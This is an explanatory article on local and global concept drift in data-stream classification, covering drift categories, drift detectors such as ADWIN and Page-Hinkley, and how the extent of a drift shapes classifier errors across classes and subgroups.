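# Local and global concept drift: how the extent of a change affects classifier errors, detection and recovery

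## Data streams, online classifiers and concept drift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. A company might use one to sort support messages into ten queues, including billing, refunds and password problems. The company trains the classifier on old messages whose correct queue its staff already know, then runs it on new ones. The classifier stays accurate as long as the new messages resemble the old ones. But customers, products and company rules change, and the data change with them. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. Spam filters are a familiar example. *Dealing with Change*, a chapter of the textbook for the stream-learning program MOA, describes how spammers keep rewriting their messages to get past the filter, so a filter trained on last year's spam gradually becomes less accurate.

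### Streams and concepts

The support messages form a data stream, a sequence of examples that arrive over time and may never end. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, treat a stream as a way of accessing data rather than a special kind of data. The learning program receives the examples in order, one at a time, and never finds out which will be the last. They also point out that a classifier in use receives two streams, one of messages that need a prediction and one of messages with their correct queue. The second runs at least one step behind the first, because there is no point in predicting a queue that is already known. At the support desk, the lag is the time an agent takes to open a message and either keep it or pass it on.

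Much of the literature also places engineering constraints on the learner. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, want a learner to process each example once and discard it, use limited memory, and have a prediction ready at any moment. Read and Žliobaitė object that none of this follows from the data arriving as a stream. They have a point, since a support desk could easily keep its whole archive. Still, most experiments on drift use one-pass learners.

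Each example consists of a message x, in practice a list of features such as which words occur in it, and its correct queue y. The concept at a given time is the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability that the next example will be message x with correct queue y. Concept drift is a change in P(x, y) over time. P(x, y) cannot be observed directly, so the evidence for drift is always statistical. Ten billing messages in a row may be chance, and the task is to recognise a change larger than chance would produce.

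Authors disagree slightly about what counts as concept drift. Read and Žliobaitė reserve the term for changes that nobody could foresee, so they treat the yearly return of summer heat as part of the concept. Most other authors count seasonal change as drift. The distinction makes no practical difference for a sorter whose inputs do not include the date, because the January rush of unwanted gifts shifts its data either way.

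### Real and virtual drift

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each message occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each queue is to be the right one for a given message.

Real drift changes P(y|x). Suppose the company decides that from Monday requests to cancel a subscription, which used to go to billing, belong in the contracts queue. The message "Please cancel my plan" then has a different correct label even though its wording hasn't changed, and a sorter that learned the old rule gets every such request wrong. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the medical example of a new strain of a disease, which can change which illness the same symptoms point to.

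Virtual drift changes only P(x). Suppose the company starts to advertise its printers, and messages about them grow from 2% of the stream to 20%. A complaint about a jammed printer still belongs with faulty products, but such complaints are now more common.

Virtual drift leaves the best possible sorting rule unchanged, but it can still raise a classifier's error rate. That rate is an average over messages, weighted by how often each occurs, so it rises when messages that the classifier handles badly make up a larger share of the stream. If the sorter is wrong on 30% of printer messages and on 5% of everything else, its overall error rate goes from 5.5% to 10% in the example above, although no message has changed its correct queue. The claim by Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, that virtual drift does not impair learning models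 therefore seems too strong. *CaDrift* (2026) describes a starker case, in which a car recogniser trained only on pictures from sunny days has to work in rain and snow. What counts as a car stays the same, but the inputs are new to the model. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this expansionary virtual drift, because the data spread into a region of the input space that was empty before.

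Changes in P(x) and P(y|x) often occur together. For example, new customers may bring both new wording and a new routing rule. The MOA textbook classifies such mixtures as real change because P(y|x) has changed, regardless of any change in P(x).

### How fast a concept changes

Sudden drift replaces one concept with another at a single step, as Monday's routing rule does. In gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist for a time while the new one becomes more common, as when the company's regional offices adopt the routing rule one by one. Incremental drift moves from the old concept to the new one in many small changes, like the slow turnover in the words customers use for a product. Recurring drift brings back an earlier concept, such as the pattern of messages that returns after every Christmas.

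Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse, and some authors use the two names for the same thing. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), which models the source of the data as a system of cause-and-effect equations, distinguishes them precisely. During a gradual drift, two complete systems exist side by side, and each example comes from one or the other. During an incremental drift, a single system's parameters shift slightly at every step. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, simulate gradual drift by increasing the probability that an example follows the new concept linearly from 0 to 1. Halfway through, about half of the cancellation requests would still belong in billing, so no single rule based on their text could sort them all correctly.

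### Learning while predicting

An online classifier keeps learning after it is deployed. The usual way to run and evaluate one is test-then-train, also known as prequential evaluation. For example, a classifier that sorts messages receives "my money has still not come back" and predicts billing. The correct label, refunds, then arrives, and the evaluation program records an error. Only then does the classifier update itself using the message and its label. Because scoring comes before training, each message is a fair test of the model, which has not yet learned from it, and every labelled message is still used for training.

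The simplest summary of the scores is their average since the start of the stream. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, show that this average makes an improving model look worse than it is, because it includes the mistakes the model made early on, when it had seen little data. The average also reacts slowly to drift. If the error rate is 10% over 50,000 messages and then 60% over the next 1,000, the average rises only to about 11%. Gama and colleagues recommend an average over a sliding window of recent scores, or one in which the weight of each score fades with age. A longer window gives a more precise estimate but takes longer to reflect a change. By their calculation, 1,000 scores estimate an error rate to within about 3 percentage points and 10,000 to within 1 point.

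All this assumes that the label arrives right after the prediction. Cerqueira and colleagues list this assumption as one limitation of their benchmark, since labels often arrive late in practice.

*Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Domingos and Hulten, 2000) introduced the Hoeffding tree, the online classifier used in many experiments on drift. Like any decision tree, it passes an example through a series of tests (does the message contain the word "refund"?) until the example reaches a leaf. In the basic version, the tree then predicts the most common class among the examples that have reached that leaf so far. Conventional tree learners choose their tests by going back over a stored training set, whereas a Hoeffding tree starts as a single leaf and handles each example once. Each leaf has a table of counts, which records how often each word has occurred with each class. When a message reaches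 a leaf, the program updates that leaf's table and can then delete the message.

The algorithm periodically uses these counts to calculate how well each possible test would separate the classes. When the best test outscores the second best by more than a certain margin, the algorithm replaces the leaf with that test and adds new leaves below it. The margin comes from the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average, and it shrinks as examples accumulate. If the best test leads by a tenth of the scoring range, about 345 examples are enough to reduce the risk of a wrong choice to one in a thousand, and about 690 reduce it to one in a million. When two tests score almost equally well, the lead may never become clear, so in practice the algorithm splits on the leading test once the margin falls below a preset value.

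A model frozen at deployment has none of these mechanisms. After the Monday rule change, it keeps sending cancellation requests to billing until somebody replaces it. The Hoeffding tree does adjust, but it may do so slowly. Domingos and Hulten assumed a stationary stream (one without drift), and in their basic algorithm the counts in a leaf never expire. A leaf that has collected 5,000 cancellation requests labeled "billing" needs more than 5,000 labeled "contracts" before its majority label changes. Further splits help little because the requests are worded the same as before. Aguiar and Cano chose the Hoeffding tree for their experiments partly because it has no built-in drift handling, which makes it easier to judge the separate detectors they attach to it.

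### What a drift detector does

A drift detector monitors a signal, usually the classifier's record of right and wrong answers, and raises an alarm when the signal changes. Aguiar and Cano feed their detectors only a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each mistake. In the support desk's case, the input would be a string of ones and zeros that doesn't include the text of the messages or the queue each belonged to. After an alarm, in the general scheme that Khan and Sadaoui set out, the classifier retrains on a buffer of recent labelled examples.

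*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduces ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which keeps a window of recent results and compares the average of its older part with the average of its newer part. The window grows while the two averages differ by no more than chance would explain. When they differ by more, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops old results, so that the window again covers only recent data. The user therefore does not have to guess how quickly the stream will change.

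The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running total instead. Each mistake raises the total and each correct answer lowers it, by amounts that depend on the average error rate so far. At an error rate of 10%, a mistake adds about 0.9 and a correct answer subtracts about 0.1, so the changes roughly cancel over a long run. The test also subtracts a small tolerance at every step so that trivial increases in error do not accumulate. If mistakes become clearly more frequent, the total starts to climb, and the test raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point.

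A false alarm is an alarm raised when no drift has occurred. A company that rebuilds its mail sorter after each false alarm discards useful training. The detection delay is the number of examples between the start of a drift and the first correct alarm. At 1,000 messages a day, a delay of 2,000 examples means two days of misrouted mail. Raising the Page-Hinkley threshold reduces false alarms but leads to longer delays or missed drifts, and every detector has a similar trade-off.

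Detection also depends on which error estimate the test monitors. Gama and colleagues ran the Page-Hinkley test with two versions of the Hoeffding tree on four synthetic streams, each with one sudden drift. When the test used the average error since the start of the stream, it missed the drift in seven of the eight combinations. With sliding windows or fading weights, it detected the drift in nearly every run, with no false alarms. Longer memory delayed detection. On a ten-class stream with the simpler tree, the average delay was 2,155 examples with the fastest fading they tried and 6,103 with the slowest.

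Experimenters can measure these things only if they know when the drift began, so they use artificial streams or, like Cerqueira and colleagues, insert artificial changes into real data. They also have to decide how late an alarm can be and still count as correct. Cerqueira and colleagues set a deadline for each dataset and count any later alarm as false and the drift as missed.

### The same total change, spread or concentrated

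Suppose the ten queues receive equal shares of the messages, in random order, and the sorter is wrong on 10% of each. One drift raises the error rate to 15% in every queue. Another raises it to 60% in one queue and leaves the other nine unchanged. The overall error rate is 15% in both cases, so a detector that receives only whether each message was sorted correctly gets statistically the same sequence of ones and zeros. After the first drift, every team sees a few more stray messages, whereas after the second, most messages meant for one team go elsewhere and the other nine queues need no repair.

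A smaller concentrated drift is even harder to notice. If the tenth queue's error rate had risen to 20%, its customers' messages would have been misrouted twice as often, but the overall error rate would have risen by only one percentage point. Aguiar and Cano therefore classify drifts by how many classes they affect and by whether they replace all or only part of a class's data. The practical question is how much the extent of a drift, as distinct from the total amount of change, determines which predictions fail, whether an alarm is raised, and how long the classifier takes to recover.

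## Kinds of drift by number of classes and extent

Aguiar and Cano classify drift by the number of classes it affects and by its extent within a class, which gives four categories: single-class local, single-class global, multi-class local and multi-class global. Other researchers measure how far the whole distribution has moved, or look for the regions of the input space that have changed. Their descriptions do not always match the four categories.

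### The four categories

The concept P(x, y) consists of one part for each class. If P(c) is the share of messages that belong in queue c, and P(x|c) is the probability that a message from that queue is x, then

P(x, c) = P(c) P(x|c)

Let P stand for the time before the drift and P′ for the time after it. A class is unaffected if P′(x|c) = P(x|c) for every x. For an affected class, one can write

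P(x|c) = (1 − a) K(x) + a O(x)

P′(x|c) = (1 − a) K(x) + a N(x)

Here K is the part of the class that stays the same, O is the old part that disappears, and N is the new part that replaces it. The fraction of the class that changes is a. Suppose 40% of refund requests move from email to chat, where they are written in short, informal sentences. Then a is 0.4 for the refunds class, K describes the requests that still come by email, O describes the emails that chat has replaced, and N describes the chat messages.

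The drift is local for a class if a lies between 0 and 1. It is global if a equals 1, because then nothing of the old distribution remains. This gives the four categories:

- **Single-class local:** exactly one class changes, and only in part. The chat window handles refunds only, and some customers still send emails.
- **Single-class global:** exactly one class changes, and completely. The company replaces refund emails with a form that produces fixed phrases.
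- **Multi-class local:** more than one class changes, each in part. The chat window also accepts password and delivery questions.
- **Multi-class global:** more than one class changes, each completely. The form replaces emails in several queues.

Aguiar and Cano require only that the new distribution of a locally drifting class be partly equal to the old one, and their formulas do not use the fraction a. In their preprint's narrower formula, a local drift only adds a new part to the old distribution, so the formula covers a class that gains a new kind of message but not one that loses a kind. Their experiments test local drifts that change less than half of a class and global drifts that change all of it, but nothing in between.

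Drifts in the same category can affect different shares of the stream. The affected share s is the fraction of arriving examples that fall in the changed part of the data. If class proportions stay constant, s is the sum of P(c) × a over the affected classes, where P(c) is the proportion of class c in the stream and a is the fraction of that class that changed. A single-class global drift affects 10% of messages when there are ten equally common queues and 50% when there are two. A multi-class local drift that changes 30% of each of ten queues affects 30% of messages, three times as many as a global drift in one of them.

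### What happens to the clusters

Aguiar and Cano used two generators to build 2,760 test streams of 100,000 examples each, with two to ten classes. One generator places centre points at random in the input space and draws examples around them, so that each class consists of one or more clusters. The other labels random inputs with a randomly built decision tree, and drift changes the tree's branches or leaves. Of the 2,760 streams, 24 have no drift, 384 fall in each of the two single-class categories, 1,092 are multi-class local and 876 are multi-class global.

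The clusters change in seven ways:

| Change | Example at the support desk | Categories in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster emerges | Customers start to ask for refunds on gift cards | Local only |
| A cluster moves | Password questions shift from the website to the new app | All four |
| A cluster splits | Delivery questions divide into courier problems and locker problems | All four |
| Clusters merge | A new invoice design leads to the same complaint from customers who used to make two different ones | All four |
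| A cluster vanishes and returns | Gift-wrapping questions stop in January and resume in December | All four |
| Classes swap clusters | Cancellations go from billing to contracts, and address changes go the other way | Multi-class only |
| A class emerges | The company opens a queue for product recalls | Single-class global only |

A swap can be pure real drift. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) simulates a swap in which two groups of examples exchange class labels while P(x) stays fixed. The old and new models disagreed on every example in the two groups and on about half of the examples overall, as one would expect if the groups made up half of the data and nothing else changed. The average features of each class also shifted sharply, but an analyst could not tell from those averages alone whether the labels had changed or the groups had moved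 in feature space.

A vanishing cluster may cause no errors. While customers send no gift-wrapping questions, the sorter can't misclassify any. If a queue normally receives only these questions, their disappearance is single-class global drift, and the overall error rate may stay the same or fall.

### Magnitude, subconcept drift and full-concept drift

Aguiar and Cano start from the classes. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, had started from the whole distribution. They define drift magnitude as the distance D(t, u) between the concepts at times t and u, and they leave the choice of distance open. In their own experiments they use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, use the total variation distance, which is easier to interpret:

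D(t, u) = ½ Σ |P_t(z) − P_u(z)|

The sum runs over all possible cases z, for example all pairs of a message and its correct queue. The factor of one half corrects for double counting, because when one case gains probability, other cases lose the same amount. The distance is 0 when nothing has changed and 1 when the old and new data have no case in common.

The 2015 paper calls a drift minor if its magnitude is below a threshold and major otherwise. It does not set the threshold, because a suitable value depends on the application. After a sudden minor drift, it probably makes sense to keep the model and refine it, but after a sudden major drift it may be better to train a new model.

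The paper also divides real drift by its scope, meaning the set of inputs x for which P(y|x) changes. In subconcept drift, P(y|x) changes for only some inputs, while in full-concept drift it changes for every possible input. The paper's example of subconcept drift is a stream of financial records in which criminals invent a new kind of fraud. The probability of fraud changes for records that fit the new scheme, but records of older kinds of fraud look as they did before. The appearance of a new class is a separate case, in which a class has probability zero at time t and a positive probability later. This happens, for example, when a web page gains an option that users could not choose before.

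Monday's routing rule causes a partial change under both schemes. Moving cancellations from billing to contracts changes P(y|x) only for cancellations, so it is subconcept drift. It is also multi-class local drift, because billing loses one cluster and contracts gains one.

"Global" describes drift across a whole class, whereas "full-concept" describes drift across the whole input space. If two of the ten queues swap all their messages, the drift is multi-class global but still only subconcept drift, because the correct queue for the other messages stays the same. Full-concept drift would require the correct queue to change for every message in all ten queues. In practice, nearly every real drift in a stream with many classes is therefore subconcept drift, and the term covers a change in 1% of inputs as well as a change in 99%.

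Aguiar and Cano also classify virtual drift differently from Webb and colleagues. When the refund form replaces emails with phrases that no customer had used before, those phrases have no earlier P(y|x) to compare with. Under Aguiar and Cano's definitions this is single-class global drift, while Webb and colleagues' definitions make it a change in P(x), to which the subconcept distinction does not apply.

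A drift can also change P(y|x) without changing the distribution of inputs within any class. Suppose a courier strike doubles the number of delivery complaints but doesn't change how they are worded. The message "I have a problem with my order" could be about a delivery or a refund, and it is now more likely to be about a delivery. P(y|x) has changed for that message, but P(x|c) is the same in every queue, so none of the four categories applies on the reading used here.

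### The drifting region

A third approach does not need classes at all. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *Localization of Concept Drift*, address the problem of identifying the individual data points that a drift affects. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, give the definition in its shortest form. Attach to each example x its time of arrival T. The drifting region is

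L = {x : P(T|x) ≠ P(T)}

A message x is drifting if knowing x helps predict when it arrived. If we mix equal numbers of messages from the week before a change and the week after it, and remove the dates, a randomly chosen message has a 50% chance of coming from the later week. If the chance is also 50% for messages like x, then x is equally common in both weeks and is not drifting. If it is 91%, x has become more common and is drifting.

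The definition applies to messages alone or to messages together with their correct queues, and the drifting region can differ between the two. Monday's rule does not change how often customers ask to cancel, so the text of a cancellation request does not help to date it, and the drifting region for messages alone is empty. When x also includes the correct queue, a cancellation request labelled "billing" must come from before Monday and one labelled "contracts" from after it, so both are in the drifting region.

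The definition does not refer to classes, so the region can have any shape. Suppose customers in Portugal send 5% of the messages in every queue, and the company's website there switches from English to Portuguese. The region is then the messages from Portugal, which are spread across all ten queues. The region can also be a subgroup within one class or the whole input space. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) cites a finding that some regions can remain stable for much longer than others even when the dataset as a whole drifts.

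*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) applies the same idea to regions. A set contains the drift if the set's total probability stays constant over time and the distribution of the data outside it does not change. The drifting region is the smallest such set, and it is non-empty exactly when there is drift.

Because total probability is constant, growth in one part of a stream reduces the share of the rest. In the earlier printer example, messages about printers grew from 2% to 20% of the stream, while all other messages fell from 98% to 80%. In the shuffled sample, a printer message therefore comes from the later week with probability 20/22, or 91%, and any other message does with probability 80/178, or 45%. By the definition, every message is drifting, although the cause of the change involves only printer messages. The survey therefore also describes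 drift segments, regions within which the distribution is stable and only the region's total share changes. The printer stream has two segments, printer messages and everything else.

Smooth distributions pose a similar difficulty, because a bell-shaped cluster has at least a tiny probability everywhere, so moving it changes the probability across the whole space. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) treats the strength of drift at a point as a continuous quantity that depends on how far P(T|x) is from P(T). An analyst can then ignore points where the difference is negligible.

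The region can also be much subtler than the class-based category suggests. In one of the 2026 paper's tests, the stream consists of photographs from ten classes, and only the class "tench", a kind of fish, drifts. The researchers put tench pictures with the head pointing one way before the change and those with the head pointing the other way after it. The drift is single-class global because the whole tench class changes. Yet a person would still call every picture a tench, and no method located the drift better than chance until the researchers raised the sample from 120 images to 500.

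### Affected share, local error rise and distance

The tench example involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The affected share s is the fraction of the stream that changes. The local error rise d is the increase in the classifier's error rate on the affected examples. The distance between the old and new distributions depends only on the data, not on the classifier. If the affected share stays the same and nothing changes for the other examples, the overall error rises by Δe = s × d.

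Three changes at the support desk show how much the quantities can differ. In each, the sorter is frozen and the distance is the total variation distance over messages and their correct queues.

| Change | s | d (points) | Δe (points) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations, which the sorter always got right, move to another queue | 4% | 100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Vague order complaints, which the sorter sends to deliveries, go from 55% deliveries and 45% refunds to the reverse | 40% | 10 | 4 | 0.04 |
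| The web form adds a new line to every message, and the sorter ignores it | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two changes have the same distance and raise the overall error by the same amount, although s and d each differ tenfold between them. The third change has the largest possible distance, but the sorter works as well as before.

In the table, Δe can never exceed the total variation distance. A frozen sorter is wrong on a fixed set of pairs of message and correct queue, and its error rate is the total probability of that set. The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set. If nothing changes outside the affected part, the distance cannot exceed s. A small distance therefore rules out a large rise in the overall error rate, but the error rate within a small group can still rise sharply. A large distance implies very little about errors.

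The product s × d does not give the change in the overall error rate when the mix of messages changes. In the printer example, d was zero for printer messages and for the rest, yet the overall error rate rose by 4.5 points. The distance was 0.18.

Webb and colleagues (2017) list two problems with using a single distance to measure drift. First, the total variation and Hellinger distances never decrease as features are added, so with many features, small differences add up and the distance is likely to be close to 1 whatever drift has occurred. Second, a single number does not show which part of the data has changed.

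Separate distances can be calculated for P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y). In a dataset of airline flights, where the classes are "on time" and "late", the flights' airports, times and lengths hardly changed from week to week at first but later changed a great deal, while the share of late flights changed substantially at first and hardly at all by the end.

The magnitude of a drift also depends on the distance used to measure it. In the 2015 experiments, each input has five features with three possible values each, which makes 243 combinations. The researchers create drift by changing the class of some combinations, and their formula for the magnitude weights all combinations equally, however often they occur. If the changed combinations are rare, the magnitude can be large while s is small, which is impossible with the total variation distance in the table.

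Even the distinction between real and virtual drift does not reliably predict errors. *One or two things we know about concept drift* (2024), the journal version of part of the survey, cites proofs that some real drift changes neither the decision boundary nor the error of the best model, and that some purely virtual drift moves the boundary. The proofs concern families of models with limited flexibility. For example, if a sorter can represent only simple rules, the best one may depend on which messages are common.

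### Limits of the class-based categories

The main weakness of the four categories is that they don't distinguish one change affecting several classes from several unrelated changes. The switch of language in the Portuguese messages changes 5% of each queue, so it is a multi-class local drift that affects all ten classes, but ten unrelated changes, one in each queue, would fall into the same category. An engineer who knew only the category would have no reason to look for a single cause or to collect new examples from Portugal. Describing the change as a region of the input space would show that it affects one group of messages with a shared feature.

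The category also depends on how the company defines its queues. If billing and contracts were a single queue, Monday's rule would not count as drift. If the company split its refunds queue by product, the chat window could count as multi-class drift instead of single-class drift, even if customers wrote the same messages. The definitions also leave unclear what to call a drift that replaces one class completely and another in part.

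New classes are the hardest kind of drift to categorize. Aguiar and Cano count the appearance of a class as single-class global drift. Suppose the new recall queue takes 10% of all messages and the ten old queues shrink equally, from 10% to 9% each. The old queues' messages read the same as before, so P(x|c) is unchanged for them, and in that sense only one class has drifted. But the joint probability P(x, c) has fallen by a tenth for every message in every old queue, so by that measure all eleven classes have changed. The definition of the drifting region also includes all eleven, because an old kind of message is now slightly more likely to come from the earlier period.

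Webb and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a new class as a separate type of drift. That seems the better choice, because a classifier has no label for a class it has never seen but may still get some examples of a changed class right.

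## How predictions fail when one class, several classes or the whole stream changes

Suppose again that the ten queues receive equal shares of the messages. The sorter is frozen and places 90% of each class's messages correctly. A drift then cuts its accuracy on the affected messages to 30% and does not change its accuracy on the rest. The local error rise d is 60 points whatever the extent of the drift, so overall accuracy depends only on the affected share s. The last column of the table gives recall, the share of a class's messages that the sorter places in the right queue.

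| What changes | Affected share | Overall accuracy | Recall of each affected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 90% | none affected |
| Half of one class | 5% | 87% | 60% |
| One whole class | 10% | 84% | 30% |
| Half of five classes | 25% | 75% | 60% |
| Five whole classes | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| The whole stream | 100% | 30% | 30% |

A class's recall depends only on how much of that class has changed. If half of it has changed, its recall is 60% whether the change affects one class or five, although overall accuracy differs by 12 points between the two cases.

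The 60% is itself an average. If half of the refund requests have moved to the chat window, the sorter still classifies 90% of the emailed requests correctly but only 30% of those sent by chat.

### Where the errors go

Suppose the sorter receives 10,000 messages, 1,000 for each queue. Before the drift it misplaces 1,000 of them. After the refunds class has changed completely it misplaces 1,600, and all 600 additional mistakes are refund requests. A manager who checks only overall accuracy sees it fall from 90% to 84% and misses that seven in ten refund requests are now in the wrong queue. In the extreme case, a class that did not exist at training time has a recall of zero.

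Where the 600 misrouted messages go determines which staff notice the drift. Precision, the share of messages in a queue that belong there, starts at 90% in every queue if the old mistakes are spread evenly. If all 600 go to billing, that team receives 1,600 messages, of which 900 are its own, and its precision drops to 56%. The refunds team receives 400 messages instead of 1,000, with a precision of 75%, and may mistake the drift for an ordinary fall in volume.

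When several classes change, the sorter may systematically confuse particular classes. Suppose billing and contracts swap most of their topics, and the frozen sorter sends 600 messages from each class to the other's queue. Overall accuracy is 78%, but recall and precision are both 30% for these two classes. Both queues still receive 1,000 messages, so their workload doesn't reveal the errors. A confusion matrix, which counts the messages for every pair of true and predicted class, would show the swap as two large new entries.

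Drift can also reduce precision in classes that have not changed. If five whole classes drift and their misclassified messages scatter evenly over the other queues, recall in the five unchanged classes stays at 90%, but their precision falls to about 67%. A third of the messages those teams open then belong in other queues. If messages from the drifting classes are misrouted only among those five, precision in the unchanged classes does not fall.

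When the whole stream drifts, predictions get worse for every customer and every team, and accuracy, recall and precision all fall sharply. An accuracy of 30% is still three times that of a random choice among ten queues, but it is too low for most companies to keep using the sorter.

### When the affected class is rare

If the class that drifts completely makes up 1% of the stream and the other nine share the rest, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.4%, while recall in the affected class falls to 30%. In 10,000 messages, the drift adds only 60 mistakes, all among the 100 messages of that class.

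The macro average of recall gives every class the same weight regardless of its size. Here it falls from 90% to 84%, as it would if the affected class made up 10% of the messages. When all classes are equally common, it equals the overall accuracy and adds no information. It also changes little when one of many classes fails. If recall for one class out of a hundred falls from 90% to 30%, the macro average loses only 0.6 points.

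Class sizes can also change while a class is failing. Suppose the refunds class has drifted completely and overall accuracy stands at 84%. Many customers give up writing, and refund requests shrink from 10% to 1% of the stream. Overall accuracy rises to 89.4%, although the sorter handles no kind of message better than before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates the two effects by splitting a change in overall accuracy into a part that comes from performance within classes and a part that comes from class frequencies. With P(c) for the share of class c and R(c) for its recall, one such split is

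ΔA = Σ P(c) ΔR(c) + Σ R′(c) ΔP(c)

where the prime marks the later value. In the refunds example the first sum is zero and the second accounts for the whole rise of 5.4 points.

### Errors lie between the old boundary and the new one

The 30% used so far is an assumption. How much a real drift reduces accuracy on the affected examples depends on how the boundary between classes moves and where the data lie.

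Suppose refund requests below €50 go to a queue for automatic payment and larger ones to a queue for manual review. The company raises the limit to €80. A sorter that followed the old rule perfectly now makes mistakes only on requests from €50 up to €80. Requests for €20 or €500 go where they should, as before. If f is the old rule and f′ the new one, the new error rate is

error = P(f(x) ≠ f′(x))

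the probability that a request falls where the two rules disagree. In a shop that mostly sells €60 headphones, half of all requests may fall in that band. In a furniture shop it may be 1%. The boundary has moved by €30 in both.

A measure based on the size of a region misses this difference, as does the formula from Webb and colleagues' 2015 experiments, which weights all inputs equally. For example, Brzezinski, Minku and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of data difficulty factors on classification*, call a region local if its geometric volume is much smaller than the whole space's. If refund requests range up to €3,000, the band is 1% of the range in both shops, but the headphone shop has fifty times as many new errors.

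With only two classes, a sorter that was 90% accurate in the band becomes 10% accurate when every label there flips, because only its old mistakes are now correct. With ten classes, an old mistake rarely matches the new label, so accuracy falls to nearly zero wherever every label changes. The 30% in the table would fit a drift that relabels two thirds of the affected messages, since the sorter would still be 90% accurate on the other third, and 90% of one third is 30%.

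A boundary can also move without changing the error rate. If the sorter has learned the €50 limit imprecisely and switches queues at €60, it misroutes requests between €50 and €60. If the company then moves the limit to €70, the sorter misroutes requests between €60 and €70 instead. When the two bands hold equally many requests, the error rate stays the same but different customers are affected. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that the error of a fixed model and the best possible model can each change without the other changing.

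### A subgroup that loses all its accuracy

The reversal in the two-class case explains a result from Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*. They use artificial data describing loan applicants by nine features, including salary, age and house value, and one of ten fixed rules decides whether each applicant gets the loan. They train a small decision tree on 10,000 applicants, then feed it 200 batches of 1,000. They gradually replace the original rule with another for a randomly chosen subgroup, such as people in a certain age range with a certain salary, and keep the old rule for everyone else.

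In the example drift, the subgroup makes up 2% of applicants. The tree is right about nearly all of them before the change and wrong about all of them after it, so overall accuracy falls by about 2 points. This is close to the largest fall a subgroup of that size can cause, because s × d cannot exceed the subgroup's share of applicants. In other drifts, the old and new rules would probably agree on some of the subgroup's applicants, and accuracy would fall less. A batch of 1,000 applicants contains only about 20 from the subgroup.

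*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) describes a less extreme example in a standard income dataset. The classifier predicts income brackets almost perfectly for women under 36 who work in the private sector, about 10% of the people in the data. Then the pay gap narrows and their salaries rise. The classifier's accuracy for these women drops noticeably, while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

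In both examples, input features define the group, which may include inputs from several classes. Even per-class figures can then fail to show the problem. The customers in Portugal, for example, send 5% of the messages in every queue. If a change of language cuts accuracy on their messages to 30%, overall accuracy is 87%, the same as when half of one class drifts. But every class also has a recall of 87%, so no queue stands out.

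The same unevenness appears in real deployments, though rarely as clearly. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) write in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that performance rarely decays uniformly when a model enters a new setting, with large losses in some subgroups and none in others. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in about 1.7 million operations performed over a decade at hospitals for US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models had the same structure as a risk calculator that surgeons use.

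The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but the decline was steeper for Black patients, who made up about a fifth of the cases. A second version corrected itself whenever ADWIN detected that predicted risks no longer matched actual outcomes in the whole population. The corrections kept the overall match stable and improved accuracy in both groups, but the accuracy gap that had opened between them remained. A model can therefore pass a check on the whole population while its predictions are still less accurate for one group. The hospitals did not use these models, so the study shows only how their predictions would have performed.

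A gap between groups is not a reliable summary by itself either. In the same pneumonia model, the gap between men and women narrowed only because predicted risk matched actual risk less closely for men, while the match stayed stable for women.

### More traffic where the classifier was always weak

As the printer example showed, virtual drift raises the error rate when more messages fall where the sorter does badly, such as in a gap between the learned boundary and the true one. For example, the sorter that switches queues at €60 when the true limit is €50 misroutes requests for amounts in between. If the company starts selling a €55 kettle that breaks easily, and these requests grow from 2% to 40% of the total, the error rate rises by the same amount. The errors increase because more requests fall into an existing gap, whereas in real drift the true boundary itself moves.

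*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* uses the term virtual drift for a zoom-in, where more of the stream starts to come from one region of the input space. A classifier that has seen few examples from that region learns only a rough version of the boundary there, which causes few errors before the zoom-in but more after it.

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) takes a view close to Aguiar and Cano's, that virtual drift may not require handling. This holds only if the classifier already matches the true boundary wherever the new data fall, which nobody can check in a region with hardly any examples so far. Virtual drift does leave the old knowledge valid, however, and *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) concludes that training a new classifier from scratch would waste it.

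Whether one model can fit both the old and new data depends on how flexible the model is. Hinder and colleagues prove that, under virtual drift, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers can always fit both without a trade-off, but linear regression sometimes cannot.

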